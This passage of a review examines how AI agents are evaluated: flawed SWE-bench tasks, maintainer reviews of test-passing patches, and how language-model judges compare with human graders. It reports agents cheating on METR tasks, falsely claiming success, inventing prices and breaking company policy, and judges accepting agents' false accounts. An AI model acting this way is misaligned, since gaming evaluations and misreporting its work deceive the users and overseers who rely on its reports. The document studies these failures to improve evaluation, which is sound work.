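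OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and it flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, human engineers reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate covers the full public set, but it counts the 445 unflagged tasks as sound.

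*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who independently audited the entire set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%. Much of the difference arises because OpenAI's totals also include tasks whose tests are too lenient. Without those, the engineers' figure falls to 24.7% and the agents' to 23.3%, close to the top of the post's range.

### Tests that accept work a person would refuse

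Maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change (a pull request, or PR) into a software project's official code. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The study covers 95 problems and five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a model or a person had written a patch. The maintainers could not run their projects' usual checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them not to object if a patch came without tests of its own.

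METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to account for strict or inconsistent reviewing. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and about 24 points below it afterward. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

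Dividing by 0.68 is equivalent to using the Rogan–Gladen correction with a false acceptance rate of zero, so it assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they do accept some bad ones, METR's adjusted figures are too high. For example, a raw acceptance rate of 34% is adjusted to 50%, but if maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected rate would be 41%.

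The maintainers refused some patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They refused others because the patch broke something else or did not fix the problem, and these are the cases where the tests missed faults in how the code worked. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, since each agent had a single attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments.

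The same study found little evidence of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and a maintainer might reject a working patch for its style. And OpenAI looked specifically at problems that a strong model kept failing.

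Under a narrower standard, a patch only has to behave like the developers' own. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) randomly sampled 50 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Seven of them (14%) behaved differently from the developers' patches. Because the sample is small, the rate among all accepted patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

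Planted errors show more directly what a fixed set of rules can miss. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes 65 defects that researchers put into AI-written scientific code. The automated checks stopped 18 and let 47 through to a reviewing model. The researchers chose the defects and knew that the automated checks could not detect some of them, so 47 out of 65 is not the miss rate to expect for naturally occurring errors.

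### Passing runs that broke the rules

An agent can pass τ-bench's database comparison after misinforming the customer or ignoring company policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, went back over the successful runs of three agents in the retail and airline tasks. A run kept its success only if it met six further conditions:

- the agent's actions followed the company's policy;
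- it described that policy accurately;
- it had really done what it said it had done;
- it reported prices, dates and other data as the tools had returned them;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered her direct questions, or explained why it had not.

The 27–78% range comes from differences between the agents. In each domain, about 27% of GPT-5's successes broke at least one condition, compared with 76% in retail and 78% in airline for Mistral-Large-3, partly because it made up prices and flight details. Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the original retail score (68% against 61%), but with the extra conditions Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

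GPT-5 did most of this grading. It was also one of the three agents being graded, and it rated its own runs the cleanest. The researchers checked a random sample of 150 of its findings by hand and confirmed 89.3%. They also read all 131 airline runs that it had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it on 94–95% of them. These checks show that most of the violations GPT-5 reported were real, but they don't measure how many it missed or whether it missed more in its own runs.

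Even with a perfect judge, the percentages would depend on how strict the conditions are. An unanswered question fails a run just as a forbidden refund does, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. Their manual reading also found faults in τ-bench itself. The program that plays the customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry out the action, and some runs passed by accident.

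Programs can do some of this checking without a model's verdict. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times each on 285 tasks and tested their trajectories with checks that a logic solver had validated. No model followed procedures at a very high rate, so the problem doesn't seem to be an artifact of GPT-5's grading. Such checks still require a written procedure, and many workplaces have unwritten rules.

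### A score that depends on how people classify cheating

METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model had cheated in a number of runs. The result depended on what METR did with those runs:

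| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The model's runs are the same in each row, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. No test could have settled the matter, because someone had to decide what counts as cheating, find the runs that fit, and choose how to score them.

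In the maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because the SWE-bench problems do not vary much in length.

### Why human reviewers disagree

Experts often disagree about whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports a study in which 35 developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments per patch. All five judgments agreed for 118 patches, or 62%.

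That does not mean the developers were bad at the job. If each yes-or-no judgment had a 9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, five developers would all agree only about 62% of the time, but their majority vote would be wrong on fewer than 1% of patches. As with panels of models, shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting, and they are likely if the task is ambiguous or everyone lacks the same information.

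Ambiguous instructions were a common problem in the SWE-bench Pro audit. The human engineers began with the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, while the investigating agents could search the project's files and run its tests. OpenAI says this access helped the agents tell real gaps in the instructions from ambiguities that nearby code would resolve. It interprets the engineers' higher count of broken tasks as a sign that the agents were too cautious, but the engineers may also have flagged some tasks whose ambiguities the code would have resolved.

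Reviewers also miss things. Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had three experts independently examine each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. If the 2026 audit is right, at least 82 flawed problems got through. The later auditors had an advantage, since they could use 64 attempts by o3 to identify suspicious cases.

In the maintainer study, some of the disagreement was about how good a patch had to be to merge. Although the maintainers refused about a third of the human patches, they rated around 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Fatigue is another plausible cause of inconsistent grading, but there is less evidence for it here. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later rounds of review, though that comparison would not detect fatigue within a round.

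Researchers can turn several opinions into one label by taking a vote, having the graders discuss the case, or sending disputed cases to someone else. All of these take a lot of work. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench took about 5,100 individual reviews, and the human part of the SWE-bench Pro audit took 1,430 before anyone looked again at the disputed cases. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, settling disagreements took a third of the experts' time. The individual judgments are worth publishing too, because a single agreed label doesn't show how close the decision was.

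### How often reviewers miss defects in agents' code

There seems to be no good published estimate of how often professional reviewers miss defects in code written by agents, though several recent studies examine closely related questions.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from bugs in real software projects. Half of its 1,000 public tasks involve bugs that the original reviewers missed and developers found only after merging the change. Reviewers could probably have caught most of these, since the researchers checked 40 bugs from the full collection and judged 37 to be real defects that were detectable from the available information. Within its first five comments, the best AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed. The benchmark can't show how often human reviewers miss bugs, because the researchers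 chose how many caught and missed bugs to include. The changes also go back to 2015, long before coding agents.

Other researchers have studied agents' code after it was merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs to the changes that introduced them. Agents' merged changes introduced bugs about as often as people's did or, in many cases, less often. This is some evidence against reviewers missing agents' defects more often than people's, but the study counted only bugs that were found later, and the agents may have had easier work. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automated code checker on agents' bug fixes and found problems that remained after review, including 23 function calls with the wrong number of arguments. It concludes that a merge alone does not show that code is good.

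The amount of review also varies. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), changes by GitHub's Copilot received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those by Devin and Codex typically got one or two quick reviews. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) looked at 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for human-written code. More discussion takes more time, but neither study shows whether it catches more defects.

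In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short files containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. The participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but the researchers found no sign in their eye movements that they read more thoroughly. The experiment had a different aim, so the researchers did not score how many faults the participants found, although they could have.

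Without a measured rate, people argue from how the code looks. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that language models produce likely-looking text, so even their faulty code seems plausible, and that people tend to check automated systems less carefully than they should. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, goes much further and says that human review of agents' code provides no genuine assurance. That claim is too strong, because the best AI reviewer in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Replacing the people would have let some defects through.

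### What "ground truth" can mean

The ground truth is the label that researchers score a check against. For a software patch, the label might record whether the patch passes the tests, whether it behaves like the developers' version, or whether a maintainer would merge it. A patch can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Errors in the labels can make a good judge score badly. If the labels come from tests, and 7 of every 50 patches that pass are wrong, as in the SWE-bench Lite sample, a perfect judge would reject those seven and the study would record a false rejection rate of 14%. A worse judge that accepted all 50 would get a perfect score on the same patches. Labels can also favour a judge that shares their mistakes. For example, scoring a GPT-5 judge against violations that GPT-5 had identified would hide any kind of violation that the model tends to overlook.

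Researchers can find some of the wrong labels with fairly little work by having a person examine only the cases where the judge and the label disagree. A good judge produces few disagreements, and they include every case where the label is wrong and the judge is right. But correcting only these labels can make the judge look more accurate than it is, because nobody checks the cases where the judge and the label agree but are both wrong. Researchers can estimate how many such cases remain by also checking a random sample of the agreements.

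## Studies comparing judges with human graders

Researchers usually test a language-model judge by having people grade the same runs and counting how often the judge's verdict matches theirs. Published agreement rates range from about 60% to over 98%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers asked the judge and what information it had access to.

### A judge agent that opens the files

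Zhuge and colleagues built their judge agent to grade small machine-learning programs written by coding agents. Their set of 55 tasks, called DevAI, has 365 requirements. In one task, the agent has to write a script that hides text in images, save the script in a particular file, put 1080p images in a results folder, and make control images containing the word "FUTURE". Some requirements depend on others; for example, the agent can't generate the images without a working script.

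The judge agent checks one requirement at a time. One module maps the project's files and their connections, a second finds the files relevant to the requirement, and a third reads them, including images and video. If the trajectory is available, a fourth module picks out the relevant passages. The last module uses a language model to judge whether all this evidence meets the requirement. In the hidden-text task, the judge can view the saved images.

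The first design had eight modules, and the researchers dropped three. The planning module was unstable. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict led to others. A search module helped little on projects of a few hundred lines. When the judge graded an agent called OpenHands using only a question to a language model, it agreed with people on 65% of requirements. Adding the file map raised agreement to 76%, then reading the files raised it to 82%, and finding the right files raised it to 90%. Adding passages from the trajectory did not raise it further for that agent. Because the researchers compared designs on the same tasks they used for the final results, the judge would probably do somewhat worse on new tasks.

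The judge agent was far faster and cheaper than the human graders, but this comparison doesn't include the time and cost of the human grading needed to find out whether the judge works.

### What 70% agreement means

The paper reports that the judge agent agreed with the human consensus about 90% of the time, and a text-only judge about 70%. It also reports that the two better coding agents met only about 29% of the requirements. A judge that always answered "not met" for those agents would then seem to agree with people about 71% of the time, so the text-only judge would be no better by this measure.

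Human graders found that OpenHands met 29% of the requirements, and the text-only judge found that it met 2%. Both figures count a requirement as met only if the agent also met every requirement it depends on. On that count, the judge and the human graders could have disagreed on at most 31% of the requirements, but the reported disagreement is 40%. The agreement rates must therefore use the simpler count, which takes each requirement on its own.

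On the simpler count, always answering "not met" would agree with people 63% of the time on average. The figure is 78% for MetaGPT, the weakest agent, and 55% and 57% for the two better ones. The text-only judge's 70% is only seven points higher than that average.

The published pass rates and agreement rates also determine the two error rates. For OpenHands, the text-only judge disagreed with people on 40% of requirements and passed 31 percentage points fewer than they did. About 4 points of the disagreement must therefore be false acceptances and 36 points false rejections. Combining the three coding agents gives:

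| Judge | Given the trajectories? | Agreement | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not met" | No | 63% | 0% | 100% |
| Text-only | No | 70% | 6% | 71% |
| Text-only | Yes | 70% | 23% | 40% |
| Judge agent | No | 88% | 13% | 12% |
| Judge agent | Yes | 90% | 9% | 13% |

Without trajectories, the judge agent accepted more unmet requirements than the text-only judge did. When it judged the agent GPT-Pilot, it accepted about 22% of the unmet requirements. But it was better at recognising finished work, which the text-only judge mostly rejected.

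When the text-only judge was given the trajectories, its agreement stayed at 70%, but its false acceptance rate nearly quadrupled. This is probably because a trajectory contains the agent's own statements about its progress, although the study did not test this explanation. The judge agent, given the same trajectories, made far fewer false acceptances and false rejections, probably because it could check the trajectories against the files.

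Before discussing their verdicts, the three human graders each agreed with the eventual consensus on 76% to 93% of requirements, depending on the grader and the coding agent. The judge agent with trajectories did slightly better than the average grader, and Zhuge and colleagues suggest that it could be more useful than a single person. The comparison favors the graders, because each grader's opinion helped form the consensus. However, the researchers deliberately gave the graders minimal instructions, so trained graders might have done better. A majority vote of the three graders beat the judge, with 94–95% agreement.

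### Judges of web agents in early 2025

Web agents complete tasks by clicking and typing in a browser. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four models on tasks ranging from online shopping to workplace software. Six web-agent researchers labelled the runs as successes or failures. A second person relabelled some of the runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

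The researchers then tested 12 judges, most of which received the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final page. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted were failures according to the experts. It also rejected 17% of the successes.

The fixed rules that came with the tasks had the opposite weakness, accepting only 55.9% of the successful runs, although their precision was 83.8%. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it allowed only the park's name.

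Neither the fixed rules nor the GPT-4o judge ranked the agents reliably. On a set of tasks called WebArena, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded 42% of the time and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33%. Both methods wrongly put Qwen2.5-VL first. The rules undercounted successes, giving GPT-4o 26% and Qwen2.5-VL 30%, while the judge overcounted them, giving 50% and 53%.

Judges made some of their errors by accepting the agent's false account of what it had done. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

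A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% when it saw a screenshot of the final page, and only slightly less, 60.7%, when it saw neither the screenshot nor a text outline of the page. The judge seems to have based its verdicts mostly on the agent's reasoning and actions.

These results are for models from early 2025. Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed, so the 70% limit would not apply to other agents even if the judges had stayed the same.

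### How the Universal Verifier works

A year later, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, described a more elaborate judge for web tasks. Researchers at Microsoft and the company Browserbase developed it and named it the Universal Verifier. It works as follows:

1. A model writes the grading criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. In earlier versions, one request produced both the criteria and the scores, and the model tended to write criteria that suited what the agent had done.
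2. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the best few for each. An important screen in the middle of a long run is then less likely to get lost.
3. It notes what those screenshots show and drops criteria that turned out not to apply. If a shopper wants ordinary blueberries only when organic ones are unavailable, the criterion about ordinary blueberries counts only in that case.
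4. It scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's text and actions and then with the screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot takes precedence.
5. A separate step looks for side effects that nobody requested.
6. The verifier gives a process score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent worked, and a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the user got what she wanted.

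An agent that finds the right product and is then blocked by a login page gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. The side-effect step caught a run in which the user asked only for a comparison of shipping costs for a car part, and the agent added the part to the shopping cart. In another run, the agent reported that a model improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%. The verifier compared this with a screenshot of the research paper's summary, which gave 2.8%.

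The verifier makes about 65 model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots, but it is not a judge agent in the sense used here because it never opens the website. The browser produced the screenshots, so they are better evidence than the agent's statements, but they cover only the pages the agent visited.

### The Universal Verifier's results

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two existing judges of web agents. The WebVoyager judge sees the screenshots and the final answer but not the full list of actions. WebJudge sees the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Microsoft's experts labelled 140 of them, and outside annotators labelled another 106. The researchers released both sets as CUAVerifierBench.

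The table shows how the outcome verdicts compared with the human labels. FA is the false acceptance rate and FR the false rejection rate.

| Judge and base model | In-house labels: FA | FR | Kappa | Outside labels: FA | FR | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
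| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

A stronger base model made the older judges much stricter. With GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-4o, WebVoyager's false acceptance rate on the in-house runs fell from 45% to 10%, but its false rejection rate rose from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's kappa on those runs fell. The researchers conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design. That is a fair reading of the kappas, but changing only WebVoyager's model also achieved most of the verifier's reduction in false acceptances on the in-house runs.

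The in-house results are probably too favourable. The lead author tuned the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments on those same 140 runs, using kappa to decide what worked. Chance also affects the scores, since identical instructions gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

The verifier also rejected about a third of the successes in both sets, so a company that uses it to measure an agent can underestimate the agent's success rate. The WebVoyager benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects the verifier's figure for its measured error rates, gives an estimate of roughly 49–55%, assuming those error rates are the same on WebVoyager's tasks.

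A low false acceptance rate did not guarantee high precision either, because precision also depends on how many runs succeed. The published figures imply that about 58% of the in-house runs succeeded but only about 17% of the outside ones, so the verifier's precision was about 99% on the in-house runs and only a little over 60% on the outside ones. The outside set had only about 18 successes, so the verifier's false rejection rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 54%.

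### Annotators who changed their verdicts

The outside annotators graded each run twice. In the first round, they saw the task, the run and the verifier's criteria, but not its scores. In the second, they also saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed.

The human graders changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), and 33 of those changes brought them into agreement with the verifier. Of the 33, 31 went from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. The one remaining change went against the verifier.

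Some of the changes were clearly corrections. One task asked for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The annotator passed the run because the agent had set the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car. In another task, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. An annotator also admitted passing a run about parcel pick-up points because the listed services sounded normal, although no screenshot showed them.

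These changes affect how much the 0.58 kappa on the outside runs can prove. In the first round, the two annotators agreed on about 80% of runs, with a kappa of 0.57. Those figures imply that they passed nearly 40% of the runs and agreed on a pass for at least a quarter. But the results in the table imply a success rate of about 17%, so the table's labels must come from the second round, after the annotators had read the verifier's reasoning.

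The verifier's kappa against the first-round verdicts was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs the annotators had passed. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for the second round. The comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge is also uneven, because the annotators never read those judges' reasons.

This does not make the first-round labels right. Good evidence can change a person's mind, and so can a confident, detailed explanation that is wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between the two because it didn't test whether the annotators would resist deliberately false reasoning.

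Rosset and colleagues also rechecked some of the expert labels in AgentRewardBench. One of their experts reviewed 30 runs that had finished in time and that the original annotators had called successes, and judged 8 to be failures. In one of these, the user wanted the item whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but the agent chose an item with a screenshot from a phone.

That is 27% of the sample, and the rate among all such runs could plausibly be between 14% and 44%. It is a share of accepted runs, so it corresponds to a precision of 73%, although the paper calls it a false positive rate. If the figure is right, the judges in the 2025 study accepted even more failures than their measured precision suggested. However, the new verdicts come from one person using the verifier's own guidelines, and nobody rechecked the runs labelled as failures.

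### How much a judge gains from acting

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models as judges with and without the ability to gather evidence. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks. For office software, files and databases, they repeated the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the end state so that the judge could inspect it. For search tasks, the judge could use the web.

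They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision with the share of successes that the judge accepts. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and is high only when both are high.

| Type of task | GPT-5 mini: without tools → with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2: without tools → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 45 → 76 | 58 → 83 |
| Word | 48 → 72 | 70 → 79 |
| Excel | 64 → 82 | 70 → 80 |
| Files and folders | 60 → 68 | 60 → 73 |
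| Postgres database | 66 → 67 | 66 → 73 |
| Broad web search | 61 → 66 | 64 → 72 |
| Multi-step web search | 68 → 76 | 63 → 82 |
| Overall | 59 → 72 | 64 → 77 |

Both models gained about 13 points overall. They gained most on PowerPoint, where opening the file helps a lot because a record of clicks shows little of what a slide looks like. They gained least on the database tasks, perhaps because the trajectory already contains the results of the agent's queries.

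An F1 score also has to be compared with a baseline. If half of the runs are successes, a judge that accepts every run scores 67. Shi and colleagues kept up to three successes and three failures for each database task, so probably about half of the runs were successes. GPT-5 mini scored 67 on those tasks even with access to the database, so its score is no evidence that it could tell good runs from bad ones.

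A stronger text-only judge can also beat a weaker judge agent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 overall without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools. According to the paper, its judge agents consistently outperform the leading text-only judges, but only the DeepSeek agent did so overall.

Letting the judge take more steps improved its scores, especially for Word and PowerPoint. Telling it to reason for longer did not reliably help, and GPT-5 mini scored 76 at the medium reasoning setting and 74 at the highest. Giving the judge more evidence could also lower its scores. A screenshot with a text outline of the screen worked best for Excel, but the screenshot alone worked better for Word. Lù and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2025, when adding the page outline to the screenshot lowered their judge's precision from 64.5% to 62.1%.

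People checked the labels for the office, file and database tasks. The labels for the broad search tasks came from a majority vote of six language models, so scores on those tasks measure agreement with other models.

### Benchmarks that test their own judges

Many benchmarks now use a language model to grade agents, and some publish a comparison of its grades with human grades. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read images and then act through simulated phone apps. Its judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, receives the whole conversation, including every tool call and result. The judge passes a run only if the agent completed the task, followed instructions, used its tools properly, caused no side effects and gave accurate information.

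Three experts labelled 100 runs, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict on 86, with a kappa of 0.709. The judge passed 34 runs, including 2 of the 56 that the experts failed, or 3.6%. The other 32 were among the 44 runs that the experts passed, so the judge must have rejected 12 of those 44, or 27%.

The researchers therefore describe their scores as a lower bound. The best agent, Claude 4.5 Opus, has a reported success rate of 48.8%, and correcting for the judge's two error rates would raise it to about 65%. The weakest agent's 11.6% would barely change, because at that level the two kinds of error cancel out. These corrections are rough because they rest on only 100 runs and assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent. Judges from two other companies' model families ranked the agents in nearly the same order. The ranking is more certain than the finding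 that even the best agent fails more than half the time.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. The benchmark contains 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law, such as calculating a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a set of files. Professionals wrote roughly four criteria for each task. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, grades one criterion at a time and sees the task, the output and a log of what the agent changed. It does not see the trajectory, so the agent's reasoning along the way cannot influence it.

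In 747 verdicts, the judge accepted 7 of 535 unmet criteria (1.3%) and rejected 4 of 212 met ones (1.9%), which gives a kappa of about 0.96. These rates are for single criteria, but an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. If the judge's errors are independent, it would wrongly fail about 7% of fully correct outputs on tasks with four criteria. It would wrongly pass about 1% of outputs that missed one criterion, and a smaller share of those that missed more.

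Judging here is much easier than deciding whether a web task succeeded, because a professional has already written criteria for what a correct answer must contain and the judge only has to check the output against them. This is a good use of a model, but most of the skilled work is in writing the criteria.

High agreement also doesn't show that the criteria are right. If a criterion specifies the wrong figure, the judge and the human grader will both apply it and agree. Vidgen and colleagues looked for such faults by having other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. They found a minor problem with the instructions, the criteria or the supporting information in 10% of those tasks, and fixed it.

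### When people make the same mistakes

Agreement among human graders is weak evidence that their labels are sound, although researchers often report it for that purpose. In the Universal Verifier experiment, the outside annotators passed nearly 40% of the runs in the first round of grading and about a quarter in the second, but their kappa with each other hardly moved, from 0.57 to 0.53. Someone looking only at agreement would have trusted the two sets of labels about equally, even though they differ on a large share of the successes.

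Comparing two graders' verdicts mainly reveals mistakes that only one of them made. It misses mistakes that both made for the same reason, such as passing a run because the agent's method looked careful. Language models can make such mistakes too, since the judges in the 2025 study also passed runs in which the agent sounded as though it had finished.

Human labels can expose a poor judge even if several of the labels are wrong. A judge that accepts 60% of the runs that human graders reject is unlikely to be useful. The labels help much less in comparing judges that already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, because a judge that catches faults the graders missed can score lower than one that misses them too. To tell those two judges apart, researchers need runs whose faults they know from another source, for example because they planted the faults themselves.

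## Tests of judges on runs whose errors are known

Researchers can get the true result of a run from a database, or from a program that compares the agent's actions with a list of correct ones. They can also insert an error into a sound run. Either way, making the same mistakes as human graders does not raise a judge's score.

These tests also have weaknesses. Database comparisons sometimes mark good work as failed, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors agents make themselves. A judge's score can also depend heavily on which runs researchers choose to include.

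### How often agents falsely claim success

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, from the public leaderboard of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. In 1,730 of the runs, the end state did not match what the task required. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed" counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

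This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human readers checked 200 of the clear cases and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check whether a fix has worked. That may be why false claims were rare there, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes.

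The second set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates personal apps such as email, payments and music. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the label doesn't depend on how they phrase a message. Advani left out two agent designs that never wrote "fail", along with runs that stopped without writing anything. In 75.8% of the remaining 1,879 failed runs, the agent had claimed success.

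Someone reading an agent's claims would care more about what share of them are false. In τ²-bench, that share was about 7%, assuming every successful run ended with a claim of completion. For the two AppWorld designs, the published counts imply 71%, mainly because those agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which failed far more often.

### Five judges on false successes

Advani then tested whether judges could distinguish false successes from true ones, using about 100 τ²-bench runs of each kind. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

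| What the judge received | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0.58 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Full trajectory and a checklist | 0.58 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Full trajectory, with instructions to go turn by turn | 0.59 | 0.46–0.54 |
| Trajectory without the closing message | 0.64 | 0.52–0.55 |
| User requests, tool calls and tool results only | 0.61 | 0.48–0.55 |
| Full trajectory and the task specification | 0.63 | 0.53 |

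The other judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which also received the task specification, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which did not. With so few runs, each figure could be off by roughly 0.08 in either direction. That is too imprecise to rank the prompts, but every judge was clearly poor at this task.

The task specification contained the customer's situation, the list of expected actions and the grading criteria. Adding it to the prompt may have helped Sonnet a little, since the score rose from 0.58 to 0.63 when both prompts included the closing message. Advani argues that the judges had enough information and failed to use it, but bases this on a change from 0.64 to 0.63. The 0.64 comes from a prompt that left out the closing message, so the two scores differ by more than the specification.

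Even so, 0.63 is surprisingly low for a judge that could compare the expected actions with the actual ones. This may be partly because the judges were missing some of the evidence. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters when preparing trajectories for a separate classifier, and the judges may have received the same shortened version. The benchmark may also have counted some acceptable work as failures.

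### Whether confident wording misleads judges

Advani attributes this to judges treating confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave runs with confident phrases a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failure. A sensible judge would also show much of this gap, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that the run failed.

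Removing the agent's wording is a better test of whether confident wording misleads the judges. Without the closing message, four of the five judges improved, but the average gain was only 0.03. Without any of the agent's prose, three improved and two got worse. If confident wording were the main problem, removing it should have helped much more. The judges apparently also had trouble telling from the tool calls and results that something had gone wrong.

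Wording alone does have some effect on judges' verdicts. In a small separate test, changing only the style of the closing message changed about a quarter of them. This fits the examples from Lù and colleagues, in which judges repeated agents' false accounts of their own clicks.

Advani also tested judges on 200 AppWorld runs, all of which had failed. In half of them the agent had claimed success, and in the other half it had admitted failure. The AUROC measured how well the judges' scores separated these two groups, and the best was 0.54. Advani reports this as poor performance, but a perfect judge, equally sure that every run had failed, would have an AUROC of 0.5. This result is therefore no evidence that judges accept failed work.

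### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the τ²-bench trajectories. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. Its AUROC was 0.94 when the training and test runs included the same tasks, and 0.83 when the test tasks were new, compared with 0.64 for the best judge.

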